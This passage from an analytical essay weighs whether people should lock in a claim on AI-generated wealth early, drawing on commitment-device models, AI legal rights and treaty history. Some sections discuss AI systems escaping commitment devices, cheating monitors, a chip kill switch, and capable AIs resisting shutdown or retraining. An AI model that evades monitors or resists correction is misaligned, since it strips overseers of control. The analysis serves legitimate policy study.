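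If people expect to lose their leverage for good, this reasoning favors decision-making rights over cash entitlements. A seat on the board, or a public vote on how companies may use their AI systems, could help people defend a dividend later. The Sanders bill includes both, and the public's shareholder votes may matter more in the long run than the first year's $1,000.

However, the new voters of the nineteenth century were also workers and soldiers, so an elite that wanted to take the vote back had to contend with people it still needed. In later work, Acemoglu and Robinson modelled coups, in which elites overthrow a democracy when they would gain more from ending redistribution than they would lose in the coup. Automated armies and offices could greatly reduce those losses. A very large entitlement would also give elites more reason to attempt a coup, so people might keep a moderate claim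 longer than an ambitious one.

### Building the device while people can still stop

A *commitment device* is anything that penalizes breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible. Mohseni models why people and an AI system might both want one. In the model, after a first period of cooperation, people can halt the move to more capable and independent AI and keep their current terms. If they let it continue, they must bargain again with a stronger AI system, so they halt whenever they expect the new terms to be worse for them.

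Suppose halting an AI gives people 5 units of wealth and the AI 5. Letting it continue would produce 20, but people expect to get only 4 of those, so they halt it and 10 units of possible wealth are lost. If the AI could bind itself to give people 6, they would let it continue and it would keep 14. Mohseni proves that when the AI can commit to a later share, people halt it only if continuing couldn't make both sides better off.

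He argues that people should build commitment devices while they can still halt the transition. The terms of these devices are set by bargaining, so people who wait will get weaker ones. The AI must also agree to a device that will constrain it later, when it may be clever enough to escape.

A device to enforce the agreement may not work if it is designed now, because engineers must make it hold against systems they have never seen. Engineers working later would know more about what those systems can do. But the argument for acting while people still have bargaining power is stronger, because a better device is no use to people who can no longer get the other side to install it.

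### Courts and constitutions

The most familiar commitment device is law. Some scholars think law has little force of its own in international politics, since no world government exists to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider whether the same is true between people and AI systems. They point out that AI companies and police forces operate under domestic law, and that a judge is unlikely to ignore a statute merely because it no longer suits the most powerful party. Law can therefore hold for some time after the balance of power changes, though Salib and Goldstein don't think it can hold regardless of that balance.

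A constitution adds protection because many officials have to cooperate to break it. But a constitution that can survive a hostile president in 2026 might not survive a hostile president with the kind of automated civil service Kulveit and colleagues describe.

People might keep their property even after losing political power. Salib and Goldstein note that foreign companies can't vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless. Governments want to keep the business these companies bring. People who live on dividends and supply nothing would need some other protection.

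The economist Robin Hanson, whose view Mohseni summarises, expects shared law to protect people. AI systems, or their owners, will need property law to deal with one another, and people could live off what they own under the same rules. Taking people's shares would then be risky if it made other owners worry about their own. But legal systems have often protected one group's property and not another's, and Zvi's prediction that AI systems will coordinate to deny humans this protection is plausible.

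A single agreement covering everything is the hardest kind to enforce in court. Salib and Goldstein reject the idea that people and AI systems could simply sign a contract not to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. If an entitlement is paid monthly, people could notice the first missed payment while they may still be able to respond.

### Remaining worth trading with

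Salib and Goldstein put more faith in trade. A promise is easier to keep when both sides gain from continuing the relationship, and they think people could have something to sell for longer than many expect. They imagine a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to spend an hour on it, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI system that is better than people at everything might hire people for less important work for the same reason.

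Whether an AI would keep an early agreement after people lose their leverage depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of computer chips, it can gain by paying people to maintain its servers, since people don't need advanced chips to live. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy, and it does better to do the work itself and take the power they would have used. Salib and Goldstein accept that the incentive to cooperate disappears in this case.

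Continued trade would keep people as well off as they were before AI only if their work passes Mohseni's test and is worth more to the AI than the resources they need.

Whether the stronger side keeps the agreement also depends on how much people own. Suppose it gains 5 a year from dealing with people, after paying what it owes them, and discounts the future at 5% a year. The relationship is then worth 100, so the stronger side would not end it to seize property worth 80. If AI takes over more of people's work and the yearly gain falls to 3, the relationship is worth only 60, and seizing the property becomes more profitable even though the agreement and the law haven't changed. A richer population would also be a more tempting target, unless its wealth came with a way to defend it.

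### Letting AI systems enforce the terms

AI systems could enforce an entitlement themselves. Developers might train them to refuse orders to cancel it, or assign some to watch the others. Such systems wouldn't get tired or need bribes, and a government that relied on them might find it hard to act without them.

Mohseni considers AI systems that spread faster when they keep more resources. Honest systems give people a share of their resources, as the entitlement requires, and cheats give nothing. Cheats spread unless the chance of catching one, multiplied by the fraction of its resources it loses when caught, is at least the share that honest systems give. If honest systems give 20% and monitors catch half of the cheats, a caught cheat must lose at least 40% of its resources. Developers can impose this penalty by retiring the systems that misbehave.

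Using AI systems as monitors adds a further risk, because some of the monitors may themselves cheat. Suppose the penalty is 80% and monitors would catch half of the cheats if every monitor were honest. A small number of cheats would die out, but once more than half of the systems cheat, too few honest monitors remain to stop the cheats from taking over. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the group they watch. He assumes that systems spread according to the resources they keep, which may not happen if people still decide which systems to copy.

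People could also keep a physical means of enforcement. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which would hurt AI systems more than people. The system could deter an AI from breaking the agreement even if it were unreliable. If a shutdown would halve the AI's output and had a one-in-five chance of working, the AI's expected loss would be 10% of its output. That is more than the 5% of resources that people would need in Mohseni's model if AI made resources twenty times as productive. But the threat depends on people's willingness to carry it out, and whoever controls the switch could use it for their own benefit.

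### Giving AI systems rights of their own

If AI systems become the stronger side, Salib and Goldstein think people should give them the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Under current law, an AI system belongs to its developer, who can shut it down or retrain it if it has the wrong goals. A capable system with such goals has reason to resist, and the developer has reason to act before it can. In their model, each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

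Contracts would let people and AI systems gain from many small exchanges, such as people providing computing power in return for a new medicine. Continued trade could then be worth more to each side than victory. A side that expected to be attacked would still have reason to attack first, so Salib and Goldstein want people to grant the rights before AI systems become dangerous. Doing so would be a believable sign of good intentions because people would be giving up the chance to keep everything the weaker systems produced.

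The proposal would also make AI systems easier to punish. A court can fine a system that owns property or bar it from trading. A human entitlement could be a tax on what AI systems earn, and those that don't pay would lose assets. But AI systems could use their wealth to become too powerful to punish, so Salib and Goldstein would forbid them to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve their own abilities without human oversight. They concede that rights would make no difference to a system with nothing to fear from a conflict and nothing to gain from trade.

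They doubt that people could reduce conflict by promising AI systems a right not to be shut down, because that right helps AI systems only at people's expense, and people would be tempted to withdraw it later. A dividend paid to people who supply nothing in return has the same weakness, since AI systems would be tempted to end it. On this view, an early entitlement is safest if the stronger side would lose something by ending it.

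### Who enforces the enforcer

Mohseni responds to such proposals by arguing that binding institutions only move the problem to whoever enforces them. If a law still protects people after they have lost their leverage, either another AI system is enforcing it or developers have built the constraint into the AI. In the first case, the enforcing system's attitude to people matters, and the second is a form of alignment. If AI remains a tool, people must rely on the humans who control it.

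Relying on an enforcer to keep an early agreement moves the problem to the enforcer, but that can make it easier to solve. People need an enforcer that follows a particular rule and is hard for the stronger side to replace, even if it doesn't love them. It may be easier to build or appoint a few of those than to make every company and government generous. Several enforcers with different makers would be safer than many copies of one model, which could all fail in the same way.

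A perfectly faithful AI system could protect a public stake that the law already recognises, but it would have no clear instruction to create one. If AI systems are likely to be aligned, the case for signing an agreement early is therefore stronger, provided people know enough to choose decent terms.

### How doubtful promises change the two-period example

The two-period example assumed that the stronger side keeps its word. Let *a* now be the chance that it keeps an agreement signed in the first period, and *b* the chance that it keeps one signed in the second. A broken agreement leaves people with the fallback of 10. If people are certain to learn which design is right,

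signing now is worth 10 + 60*a*

waiting is worth 10 + 90*b*(1 − *h*).

The two are equal when *h* = 1 − 2*a*/(3*b*).

| Chance of keeping an early deal (*a*) | Chance of keeping a late deal (*b*) | Value of signing now | Value of waiting if *h* = 0 | Break-even *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 58 | 82 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 40 | 82 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 58 | 55 | None: always sign now |

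If early and late deals are equally likely to last, the break-even closing chance stays at 1/3, however unreliable both are. General distrust of AI companies or governments is therefore no reason to prefer one date to the other, though it does make any agreement less valuable. If *a* and *b* are both 0.1, signing now adds only 6 to the fallback, so people should not give up much for an early deal.

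Someone who favors waiting could argue for the second row, because an early deal has to survive more change and later negotiators may have better ways to check what AI systems are doing. People would then be right to wait even if the closing chance were a little above one half. The third row fits Mohseni's argument that people can demand stronger commitment devices while they can still halt the transition. An early deal would also have more time to become part of ordinary life, so that voters expect the payments and there are institutions to defend them.

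There is little evidence for choosing between these rows apart from the record of past treaties. The second row requires enforcement to improve faster than people lose the power to insist on it. That could happen over a few years if research on monitoring AI goes well, but it becomes less plausible the longer people wait.

The size of the claim may matter as much as its date, because the stronger side gains less by breaking a smaller promise. Suppose the chance that it keeps its promise is 0.5 for a full design and 0.9 for the guaranteed minimum, which is worth 50. Even if the window were certain to close, the minimum would then be worth 41 after the concessions of 5, and the full design 40. When promises were certain to be kept, the full design was worth 70 and the minimum 45.

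## What happened to agreements signed before their stakes were known

Nobody has yet signed an agreement about an AI-run economy, but governments have often divided up or set aside valuable things before knowing what they were worth. Five such decisions, made between 1959 and 1992, concerned Antarctica, outer space, the deep seabed, Alaska's oil money and Russian industry. Their outcomes give some evidence on whether people can repair terms they set too early, and on who benefits when they do.

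### Antarctica and a review that nobody requested

By the late 1950s, seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of them. The historian Peter Beck cites John Heap, who worked on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office for nearly thirty years and thought "fear of chaos" over these claims was a main reason for the 1959 treaty. Nobody knew at the time whether the continent held minerals worth extracting.

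The Antarctic Treaty put the dispute over territorial claims on hold. Under Article IV, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Antarctic Treaty*, nothing a country does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can strengthen its claim, and no country can make a new claim or enlarge an old one. The treaty does not mention mining.

*Peaceful Purposes Only*, a newspaper summary from December 1959, reports that the parties could amend the treaty at any time if they all agreed, and that after thirty years any party could call a conference to review it. Forethought suggests that this review clause may have made the treaty possible. If so, a small concession was enough, because the clause offered a delayed exit more than a fresh negotiation. Under Article XII, a majority at the conference could approve an amendment, but it would take effect only if every country with decision-making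 rights ratified it. If some did not, any party could eventually leave. The thirty years ended in 1991, and no country has called the conference.

The parties dealt with mining separately. In 1988 they adopted the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, which would have allowed mining under supervision. Australia and France then refused to ratify it, and because both had territorial claims, the convention could not take effect without them. In 1991 the parties instead signed the Madrid Protocol, which bans mining.

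The Protocol's mining ban has no expiry date, though International Trade Centre's *Antarctic Treaty* describes it as a 50-year ban, a common misreading. From 2048 any country with decision-making rights can call a review conference, but under Article 25 the ban continues unless binding rules for mining are in force. As under the 1959 treaty, a country that wanted an approved change can eventually withdraw if the change does not take effect.

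The freeze has survived large changes in the balance of power since 1959. The Soviet Union no longer exists, and China and India, which had no part in the original negotiations, now help run the system. NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* lists 54 parties, 29 of which control decisions, and reports that none of the seven claimants has given up its claim. But nobody has found a mineral deposit in Antarctica that would be profitable to extract, so no government has yet had a strong reason to break the terms.

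### Space law without a rule on mining

When governments signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, nobody had walked on the Moon, and only the United States and the Soviet Union could send people into space. Article II forbids countries to claim the Moon or any other celestial body as territory. Article I requires them to explore and use space for the benefit of all countries, whatever their level of development. The treaty does not settle whether someone who digs up lunar ice owns it. Some argue that mining would be appropriation, which Article II forbids. Others compare the Moon to the high seas, which no country can own but where anyone can keep the fish they catch.

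The Moon Agreement of 1979 tried to close this gap through a form of staged renegotiation. It made the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and committed its parties to negotiate detailed rules once mining was about to become feasible. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and fewer than twenty countries are parties today.

Countries with space industries then settled the question for themselves. A 2015 American law lets US citizens own and sell what they extract from asteroids or the Moon. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States and seven partners signed in 2020, state that extracting resources is not in itself a national claim. More than fifty countries have now signed, though Russia and China have not. A United Nations working group is still discussing the question.

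The parties have never amended the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, and no country has claimed the Moon. But Article I's promise that the exploration and use of space will benefit all countries has not produced a fund, a payment or a body that could order payments. A country without a space programme has little to rely on except that promise. An agreement that AI should "benefit all of humanity" would likewise give people little beyond the promise itself.

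### Seabed rules that the richest countries refused to sign

In the 1960s, engineers predicted that companies would soon make fortunes from nodules of nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese on the deep ocean floor. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed treating the seabed beyond national waters as the common heritage of mankind. Developing countries feared that a few industrial countries would take everything, and they had a large majority in the negotiations that followed.

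The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 gave them most of what they wanted. It is the closest of the five cases to an early entitlement, because it created a legal claim on production before there was any. It set up a publicly owned mining company, the Enterprise, and an International Seabed Authority to license mining and share the proceeds. The United States, the United Kingdom and West Germany refused to sign.

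By November 1993, sixty countries had ratified the convention, enough for it to take effect a year later. Nearly all were developing countries, which had little money for the Authority and no companies able to mine. By then the Soviet bloc had collapsed, governments had more faith in markets, and low metal prices had made seabed mining look decades away. In July 1994, negotiators adopted a second agreement that overrides the convention wherever the two conflict.

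| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise | Member countries must finance its first mine | No duty to finance it, and it starts with joint ventures |
| Technology | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise on fair terms if the open market does not supply it | No such duty |
| Output | A ceiling protects countries that mine the same metals on land | No ceiling |
| Annual fee | $1 million from the start of a contract | A fee only once commercial production begins |
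| Voting | No seat reserved for the United States by name or size | A seat for the largest economy, and blocking power for groups of countries |
| Later review | Three-quarters of countries could eventually change the system for everyone | Clause removed |

Developing countries kept the principle of common heritage, the Authority, a rule reserving part of each miner's explored area for those countries or the Enterprise, and a duty to share the proceeds fairly. They lost most of the terms that would have taken money or control from mining companies and their governments. They also lost the review clause, under which they could have used their majority to reopen the bargain.

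It is hard to say whether developing countries should regret the 1982 terms. Several industrial countries had already passed their own mining laws, so the original convention, left unchanged, might have governed only countries that had no means of mining. The 1994 negotiators also worked from an existing text, and a new negotiation in the more market-minded 1990s might never have produced the common heritage principle. If so, the early agreement helped developing countries even though much of it did not survive.

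The concessions also failed to bring in the United States, for which negotiators had reserved a seat. Britain and Germany joined, but the US Senate has never approved the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 US law, and The Metals Company applied for one within days.

### Alaska's protected fund and unprotected dividend

When Alaskans created the Permanent Fund in 1976, they knew that oil money was coming but not how much. Oil companies had found the Prudhoe Bay field in 1968, and the state had quickly spent the $900 million it received from selling drilling rights in 1969. Voters approved the fund as a constitutional amendment a year before oil began to flow through the new pipeline. The amendment requires at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income to go into the fund, and the state can use this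 principal only for investments that produce income.

The amendment left the income itself to ordinary law. In 1982 the state paid its first dividend, $1,000 to each resident, and its legislature adopted a formula for later years. If *Y*₁ to *Y*₅ are the fund's net income in the last five years and *N* is the number of eligible residents, each person should receive roughly

½ × 21% × (*Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + *Y*₃ + *Y*₄ + *Y*₅) / *N*.

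With an average income of $4 billion a year and 600,000 recipients, this comes to $3,500 each. Averaging over five years keeps one bad market year from wiping out the payment.

The state followed the formula for more than three decades. Then oil prices collapsed, leaving the state, which has no income tax, with a budget deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator and two former senators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the formula alone could not release any money. The legislature has to approve the dividend each year, like other spending, and the governor can veto it.

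The formula is still law, but it has not determined the payment since. Mike Dunleavy won the 2018 election for governor on a promise to restore the full dividend, but the legislature did not agree to it. In 2018 the legislature passed a law limiting its annual draw from the fund to about 5% of the fund's average value, and legislators now argue every year about how much of that draw to pay as dividends.

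| Year | Payment per person | Of which energy relief |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | – |
| 2016 | $1,022 | – |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $298 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | – |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $200 |

The 2024 figures come from Juneau Empire's *This year’s Permanent Fund Dividend is $1,702*. Budget negotiators set the main payment that year at a quarter of the draw, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska lawmakers settle on roughly $1,650 PFD, energy relief amount* (2024). The next year, lawmakers simply wrote $1,000 into the budget, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). In the spring of 2026, a House committee voted for about $3,800 while Senate leaders held out for $1,000, KMXT's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026) reported. The Senate largely prevailed, and Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's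 *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) lists the final figure as $1,200, including the energy payment.

Meanwhile the fund has grown from a first deposit of $734,000 to $83 billion (Fortune, 2025). After inflation, the dividend each Alaskan received in 2025 was worth less than a third of the first one, paid in 1982.

The Sanders bill has the same weak point, because it would protect the public's shares much better than the annual payment.

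### Russia's equal vouchers

In October 1992, Russia began handing out vouchers that people could exchange for shares in state companies. Every citizen, regardless of age or income, could collect one for 25 rubles. Each had a face value of 10,000 rubles, then about $40 according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Quiet Start for Russia's Privatization*. By the end of January 1993, about 146 million people had collected theirs, according to a World Bank volume on the programme.

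Nobody knew what the companies were worth, because Russia had no stock market and prices rose by more than 1,000% in 1992. The government fixed the number of vouchers per person but did not guarantee what a voucher would buy. It let people sell their vouchers immediately, for respectable reasons. Poor families could raise cash, and investors who bought many vouchers might acquire enough shares to make managers run a company properly.

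The equal claim covered much less than it appeared to. Managers and workers already controlled the factories and had allies in parliament, so reformers had to buy their support. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Privatizing Russia*, report that in 78% of the companies registered by July 1993, employees chose a plan that let them and their managers buy 51% of the shares for far less than market value. Voucher auctions sold only about a fifth of a typical company. In a survey described in the World Bank volume, insiders ended up with about 70% of the shares and outside investors with 14%.

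Vouchers were also cheap, selling for less than $10 until June 1993. Boycko and colleagues calculated that all of Russian industry was worth between $5 billion and $10 billion at auction prices, about as much as one large American company. Even if the government had divided all of it equally among 150 million people, each would have received only $33 to $67. The truck maker ZIL, which had more than 100,000 employees and valuable land in Moscow, was worth $16 million at those prices.

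One explanation is that many factories were nearly worthless, but Boycko and colleagues put more weight on the weakness of outside shareholders. According to the World Bank's summary of their argument, insiders could take a company's value by raising wages, selling its assets cheaply to their own businesses or tampering with the list of shareholders. Voucher buyers paid little because they doubted that they could enforce their claim, so the market price reflected the risk of a broken promise years in advance.

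Forethought's account, in which most Russians sold their privatization vouchers almost at once, looks exaggerated. A poll reported in The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization* as the programme was ending found that fewer people had sold.

| What people did with their voucher | Share |
|---|---|
| Invested it | 46% |
| Sold it for cash | 30% |
| Gave it away | 12% |
| Nothing | 12% |

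People who sold their vouchers early missed a rise in the price to more than $20 by November 1993. But those who kept them did not necessarily do better. The Moscow Times' *The Voucher a Compromise That Worked* reports that the price fell from nearly 50,000 rubles in late March 1994 to 20,000 on 1 June. Investment funds had collected about 30% of all vouchers by then, and some unlicensed funds collapsed after their directors disappeared with the proceeds. A ban on selling vouchers would have protected people from bad sales but not from dishonest fund managers.

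A decade later, ownership of large Russian firms was highly concentrated. Guriev and Rachinsky (2005), in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism*, traced the owners of about 1,700 large firms and found that 22 people or groups controlled around 40% of the sample, by either sales or employment. Russians often blame this on the "loans for shares" deals of 1995–96, in which a few businessmen obtained stakes in major companies through rigged auctions. Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, agrees that the auctions looked corrupt, but calculates that the stakes amounted to only 8–10% of the stock market at the time. He finds that the biggest winners were Soviet-era managers, who already ran the factories.

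By 2003, 77% of Russians in one poll wanted the government to reconsider the results of privatisation in whole or in part. A large revision came after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but it was not a second distribution to citizens. OSW's *Putin's elite divides the spoils in Russia* (2025) describes how the state has seized companies and given many of them away or sold them at artificially low prices to reward loyalty within Putin's inner circle. Meduza's *Russia approves 10-year statute of limitations for privatization cases* (2026) reports that courts have been ignoring time limits in disputes over property privatised 15 to 30 years ago. The planned ten-year limit would not apply to seizures on anti-corruption or "anti-extremism" grounds, so a determined prosecutor could probably get around it.

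### Which terms lasted

| Agreement | What lasted | What changed | Who gained most from the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Freeze on territorial claims | A ban on mining filled a gap | Opponents of mining |
| Outer Space Treaty | Ban on territorial claims | Countries began granting rights to extracted resources | Countries and companies able to mine |
| Law of the Sea Convention | Common heritage and the Authority | Financing, technology, output and voting rules | Industrial countries |
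| Alaska Permanent Fund | Protected principal | The legislature stopped following the dividend formula | The state budget and those it spares from taxes |
| Russian vouchers | Private ownership, though not equal ownership | Insiders and large investors gained control | Managers, tycoons and later Putin's allies |

Alaska offers the clearest test of whether legal protection helps, because the same voters and politicians dealt with a protected principal and an unprotected dividend. The state has kept the principal intact and cut the dividend. Legal protection may not explain all of the difference, though, because spending the principal would reduce the money available for every future budget, whereas cutting the dividend frees money at once. Protection for the principal is also incomplete. The constitution does not require the state to top it up for inflation, and in some years the legislature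 has not done so.

The seabed case shows that an agreement's formal protections have little force against countries that have not accepted it. The 1982 convention was difficult to amend, and its supporters had the votes to block changes they disliked, but industrial countries stayed out until those supporters agreed to override it. People could face the same difficulty if they signed a demanding agreement with some AI companies but the strongest company, or a foreign government, refused to join.

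The kind of obligation also seems to matter. Most of the terms that lasted require somebody not to do something, such as claim territory, mine or spend the principal. The terms that shrank or disappeared mostly required somebody to hand over money, technology or control, year after year. An entitlement to output is an obligation of this second kind, which is discouraging. People might do better to secure ownership first and write the payout rule into the same protected text, so that stopping the payments would require a deliberate and visible breach. Alaskans protected the fund but not the payout, and protecting the payout formula too would have made it harder to cut. It would also have forced the state to find other money in 2016, perhaps by taxing incomes.

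### Who benefited from repairs

In the seabed and Russian cases, changes favored those who had the money, the machinery or control of the state. The same is mostly true in space, where the countries most likely to mine are writing the rules on ownership. The Alaska case is less clear. A smaller dividend takes the same amount from everybody, which is a much larger share of a poor family's income than a rich family's, but the money saved also pays for schools and other services that poor families use.

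Antarctica is the exception. Australia and France, which are not superpowers, stopped a mining convention that the United States had helped negotiate. They could do this because the convention needed their consent and nobody could easily mine without a convention. Neither condition held for the seabed, where a company could in principle mine under its own country's law.

People should therefore not sign bad terms on the assumption that they can improve them later. Terms can be revised, but the side that has grown stronger usually shapes the revision, unless nothing can change without the weaker side's consent. This also counts against waiting, because people who have signed nothing would face the same stronger side with no existing terms to defend. Developing countries at least entered the talks of the 1990s with a convention about to take effect.

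### How much weight five cases can bear

Five hand-picked agreements can't give a value for *a*, the chance that the stronger side keeps an early deal. They are also unusually well known. Scholars study lasting treaties and spectacular failures like Russia's vouchers, but many agreements that the parties quietly dropped after a few years have left little trace. A list of famous treaties will therefore tend to make early agreements look more durable than they are. Nobody has yet made serious money from minerals in Antarctica, in space or on the deep seabed, so although those three agreements have survived many changes in power, they haven't yet faced a large temptation to break them.

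These cases differ most from an AI-run economy in that every party still had some leverage. Developing countries had votes at the United Nations, and their signatures made the seabed rules more legitimate. Alaskans could vote out their governor. Russians in the 1990s were still workers, soldiers and voters, and President Yeltsin needed their support to win a referendum in 1993 and an election in 1996.

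The 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, which is not among the five, turned out much worse. In it, the United States guaranteed the Sioux a large reservation that included the Black Hills, and agreed that no part of it could change hands unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. Prospectors found gold in the hills in 1874. By then the Sioux were losing the buffalo herds they lived on, and many depended on government rations, which Congress threatened to stop unless they gave up the land. About a tenth of the men signed, and in 1877 Congress took the Black Hills anyway. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of compensation that came to more than $100 million with interest. The Sioux have refused the money and still want the land.

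## How to choose when the probabilities cannot be trusted

We can't tell from five past agreements how likely an AI company is to keep its word, and the evidence from 2026 gives only a rough idea of how fast people are losing leverage. Suppose one adviser puts the closing chance *h* at 5% and another at 60%. If people are certain to learn which design is right, the first adviser would wait and the second would sign a full design now. Their estimates average 32.5%, just under the break-even of 33.3%, but that difference is too small to justify waiting.

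Economists and statisticians have developed ways to choose without agreed probabilities. People could compare the worst outcomes of each choice, compare how much they might regret each one, or adopt a plan that changes as events unfold.

### Worst cases and regrets

In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whether they have to bet on red or black. No single estimate of the second urn's mix explains this, since anyone who thinks red is unlikely there should prefer to bet on black from that urn. People seem to dislike *ambiguity*, the economists' term for not knowing the odds.

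In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that this behaviour can follow a consistent rule. A person who uses it keeps a set *C* of probabilities that seem plausible and works out the expected benefit *u* of each choice under every one of them. They then pick the choice *f* whose lowest expected benefit is highest:

max over *f* of [min over *P* in *C* of E_*P*(*u*(*f*))].

This rule is called *maxmin expected utility*. If *C* contains only one probability, the rule reduces to ordinary expected value. If people can't rule out any probability, they compare only the worst outcomes.

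The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a different rule in 1951, called *minimax regret*. The *regret* from a choice is the best result people could have had in the future that arrives, minus the result they got. Savage's rule is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| Choice | Window shuts | Window stays open | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 100 or 40 | 10 | 90 |
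| Sign one design | 100 or 40 | 100 or 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Sign the guaranteed minimum | 45 | 95 or 45 | 45 | 55 |

The minimum is worth 50, and people give up 5 in concessions for it. If they can still act later but learn nothing in the meantime, they should keep the minimum, because a wrong guess would leave them with only 35.

The minimum comes out ahead on both rules, but only by 5, and nobody can value an entitlement in an unknown economy that precisely. If the minimum is worth *m* before the concessions, its worst outcome is *m* − 5 and its largest regret is 105 − *m*, so on either rule it beats signing one design only if *m* is above 45.

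The agreement between the two rules is also less reassuring than it looks, because here they amount to the same calculation. Whichever economy arrives, people could have had 100 by signing the right design at the start, so regret is always 100 minus the outcome.

### What people put on the list

The rules give different answers if people consider one more future, in which the stronger side breaks every agreement. Waiting and signing a full design then both leave people with 10, while the minimum leaves them with 5 because they made concessions and got nothing in return. The minimum now has the lowest worst outcome of any choice. Its largest regret is still 55, because in the new future it falls only 5 short of the best choice.

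Puppe and Schlag (2007) address a common complaint about worst-case rules, that they depend entirely on the bleakest future. They show that if every outcome in some futures is worse than every outcome in the others, a person can ignore the bad futures and still satisfy the usual axioms for the rule. A future in which nobody keeps promises comes close to meeting this condition, so ignoring it may be legitimate.

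Regret has the opposite weakness, because it depends on which choices are available. Suppose people could also demand nearly all the shares in AI companies, which would be worth 160 in economy A and nothing in economy B. If economy A arrives and the window has shut, people who signed the minimum will have 45 when they could have had 160, a regret of 115. Design A now has the smallest maximum regret, at 60. Nobody following the rule would demand the shares, because that choice has a maximum regret of 100, but adding it as an option changes their choice from the minimum to design A. A campaigner could exploit this by putting forward a proposal that nobody intends to adopt.

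*Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) treats such reversals as a sign that a person perceives ambiguity, which makes the reversals less irrational than they seem. But they cause problems when people decide in stages. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) points out that it is unclear whether options already passed up should still count. A population that waited would have to decide whether to judge a late offer against the early deal it could have signed.

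People could also ask for half of each design, some shares and some claim on tax revenue, an option the table omits. If each half is worth half as much as the whole, the mixture is worth 70 in both economies. Its worst outcome is 70 and its largest regret is 30, so it beats the minimum on both rules. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms include this preference for hedging, requiring that someone who is indifferent between two choices like a mixture of them at least as much. In practice half the shares might bring much less than half the control, but the mixture would still come out ahead if it were worth a little more than 45 in each economy.

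The minimum instead offers a chance of getting 95, if the window stays open and people learn the answer. A worst-case rule ignores that chance. It also treats a 1% chance of the window closing the same as a 99% chance, because it considers only whether closure is possible. At 1%, with learning certain, waiting is worth 99.1 and the minimum 94.5, but the rule still favours the minimum because its worst outcome is 45, compared with 10 for waiting. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a survey of climate economics, calls decisions based on the worst case "often too conservative".

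### Using what people do know

People usually know something about the odds, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule lets them use it. Suppose they trust the even odds on the two economies but know nothing about *h*. They should then sign the full design, because it is worth 70 whatever *h* is, while the minimum could be worth as little as 45. If they doubt the even odds too, they should prefer the minimum only if, for all they know, their chance of picking the right design could be below 1 in 12. That threshold rises to 5 in 12 if they are sure that *h* is at most 60% and that they will learn the answer, because the minimum is then worth at least 65.

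Regret can also apply to expected values. The next table shows, under each adviser's estimates, how much each choice would lose compared with the one that adviser thinks best.

| Choice | Loss if *h* is 5% | Loss if *h* is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 24 |
| Sign the minimum | 3 | 5 |
| Sign a full design | 25.5 | 0 |

Both advisers would consider the minimum a small mistake. Savage defended his rule in 1951 partly for groups like this, whose members must act together but disagree about the odds. The rule gives them a compromise that nobody thinks is terrible. This is a better argument for the minimum than its narrow lead in the worst-case table, but it depends on people learning the answer. If they have only an even chance of doing so, the minimum's largest loss is 11, close to the full design's 11.25.

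Climate research suggests that the choice of rule can shift a decision by decades. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) compared emissions policies across 100 models of the climate and economy. The policy with the smallest maximum regret reached zero emissions in 2050, nearly thirty years before the policy that maximised average welfare with all 100 models treated as equally likely. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused roughly four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and about fifteen times as much in the worst cases.

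Some of this gap may have little to do with worst cases. A policy that minimised *average* regret also reached zero in 2050. If the list of policies and the units are the same, minimising average regret is identical to maximising average welfare. The gap between those two policies must therefore come from how Rennels and colleagues measured regret or from the policies they compared.

Minimizing maximum regret favors early action only if people can lose more by acting late than by acting early. In the two-period example, they can lose 90 by waiting and 60 by signing a wrong design. But suppose the wrong design were worth nothing and people were certain to learn which design was right if the window stayed open. They could then lose 100 by signing at once, so waiting would have the smaller maximum regret, still 90.

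### Which doubts bring a decision forward

Risk with known probabilities generally makes waiting more valuable, as in the McDonald and Siegel model. Economists at first got conflicting answers about whether ambiguity, where the probabilities themselves are uncertain, does the same.

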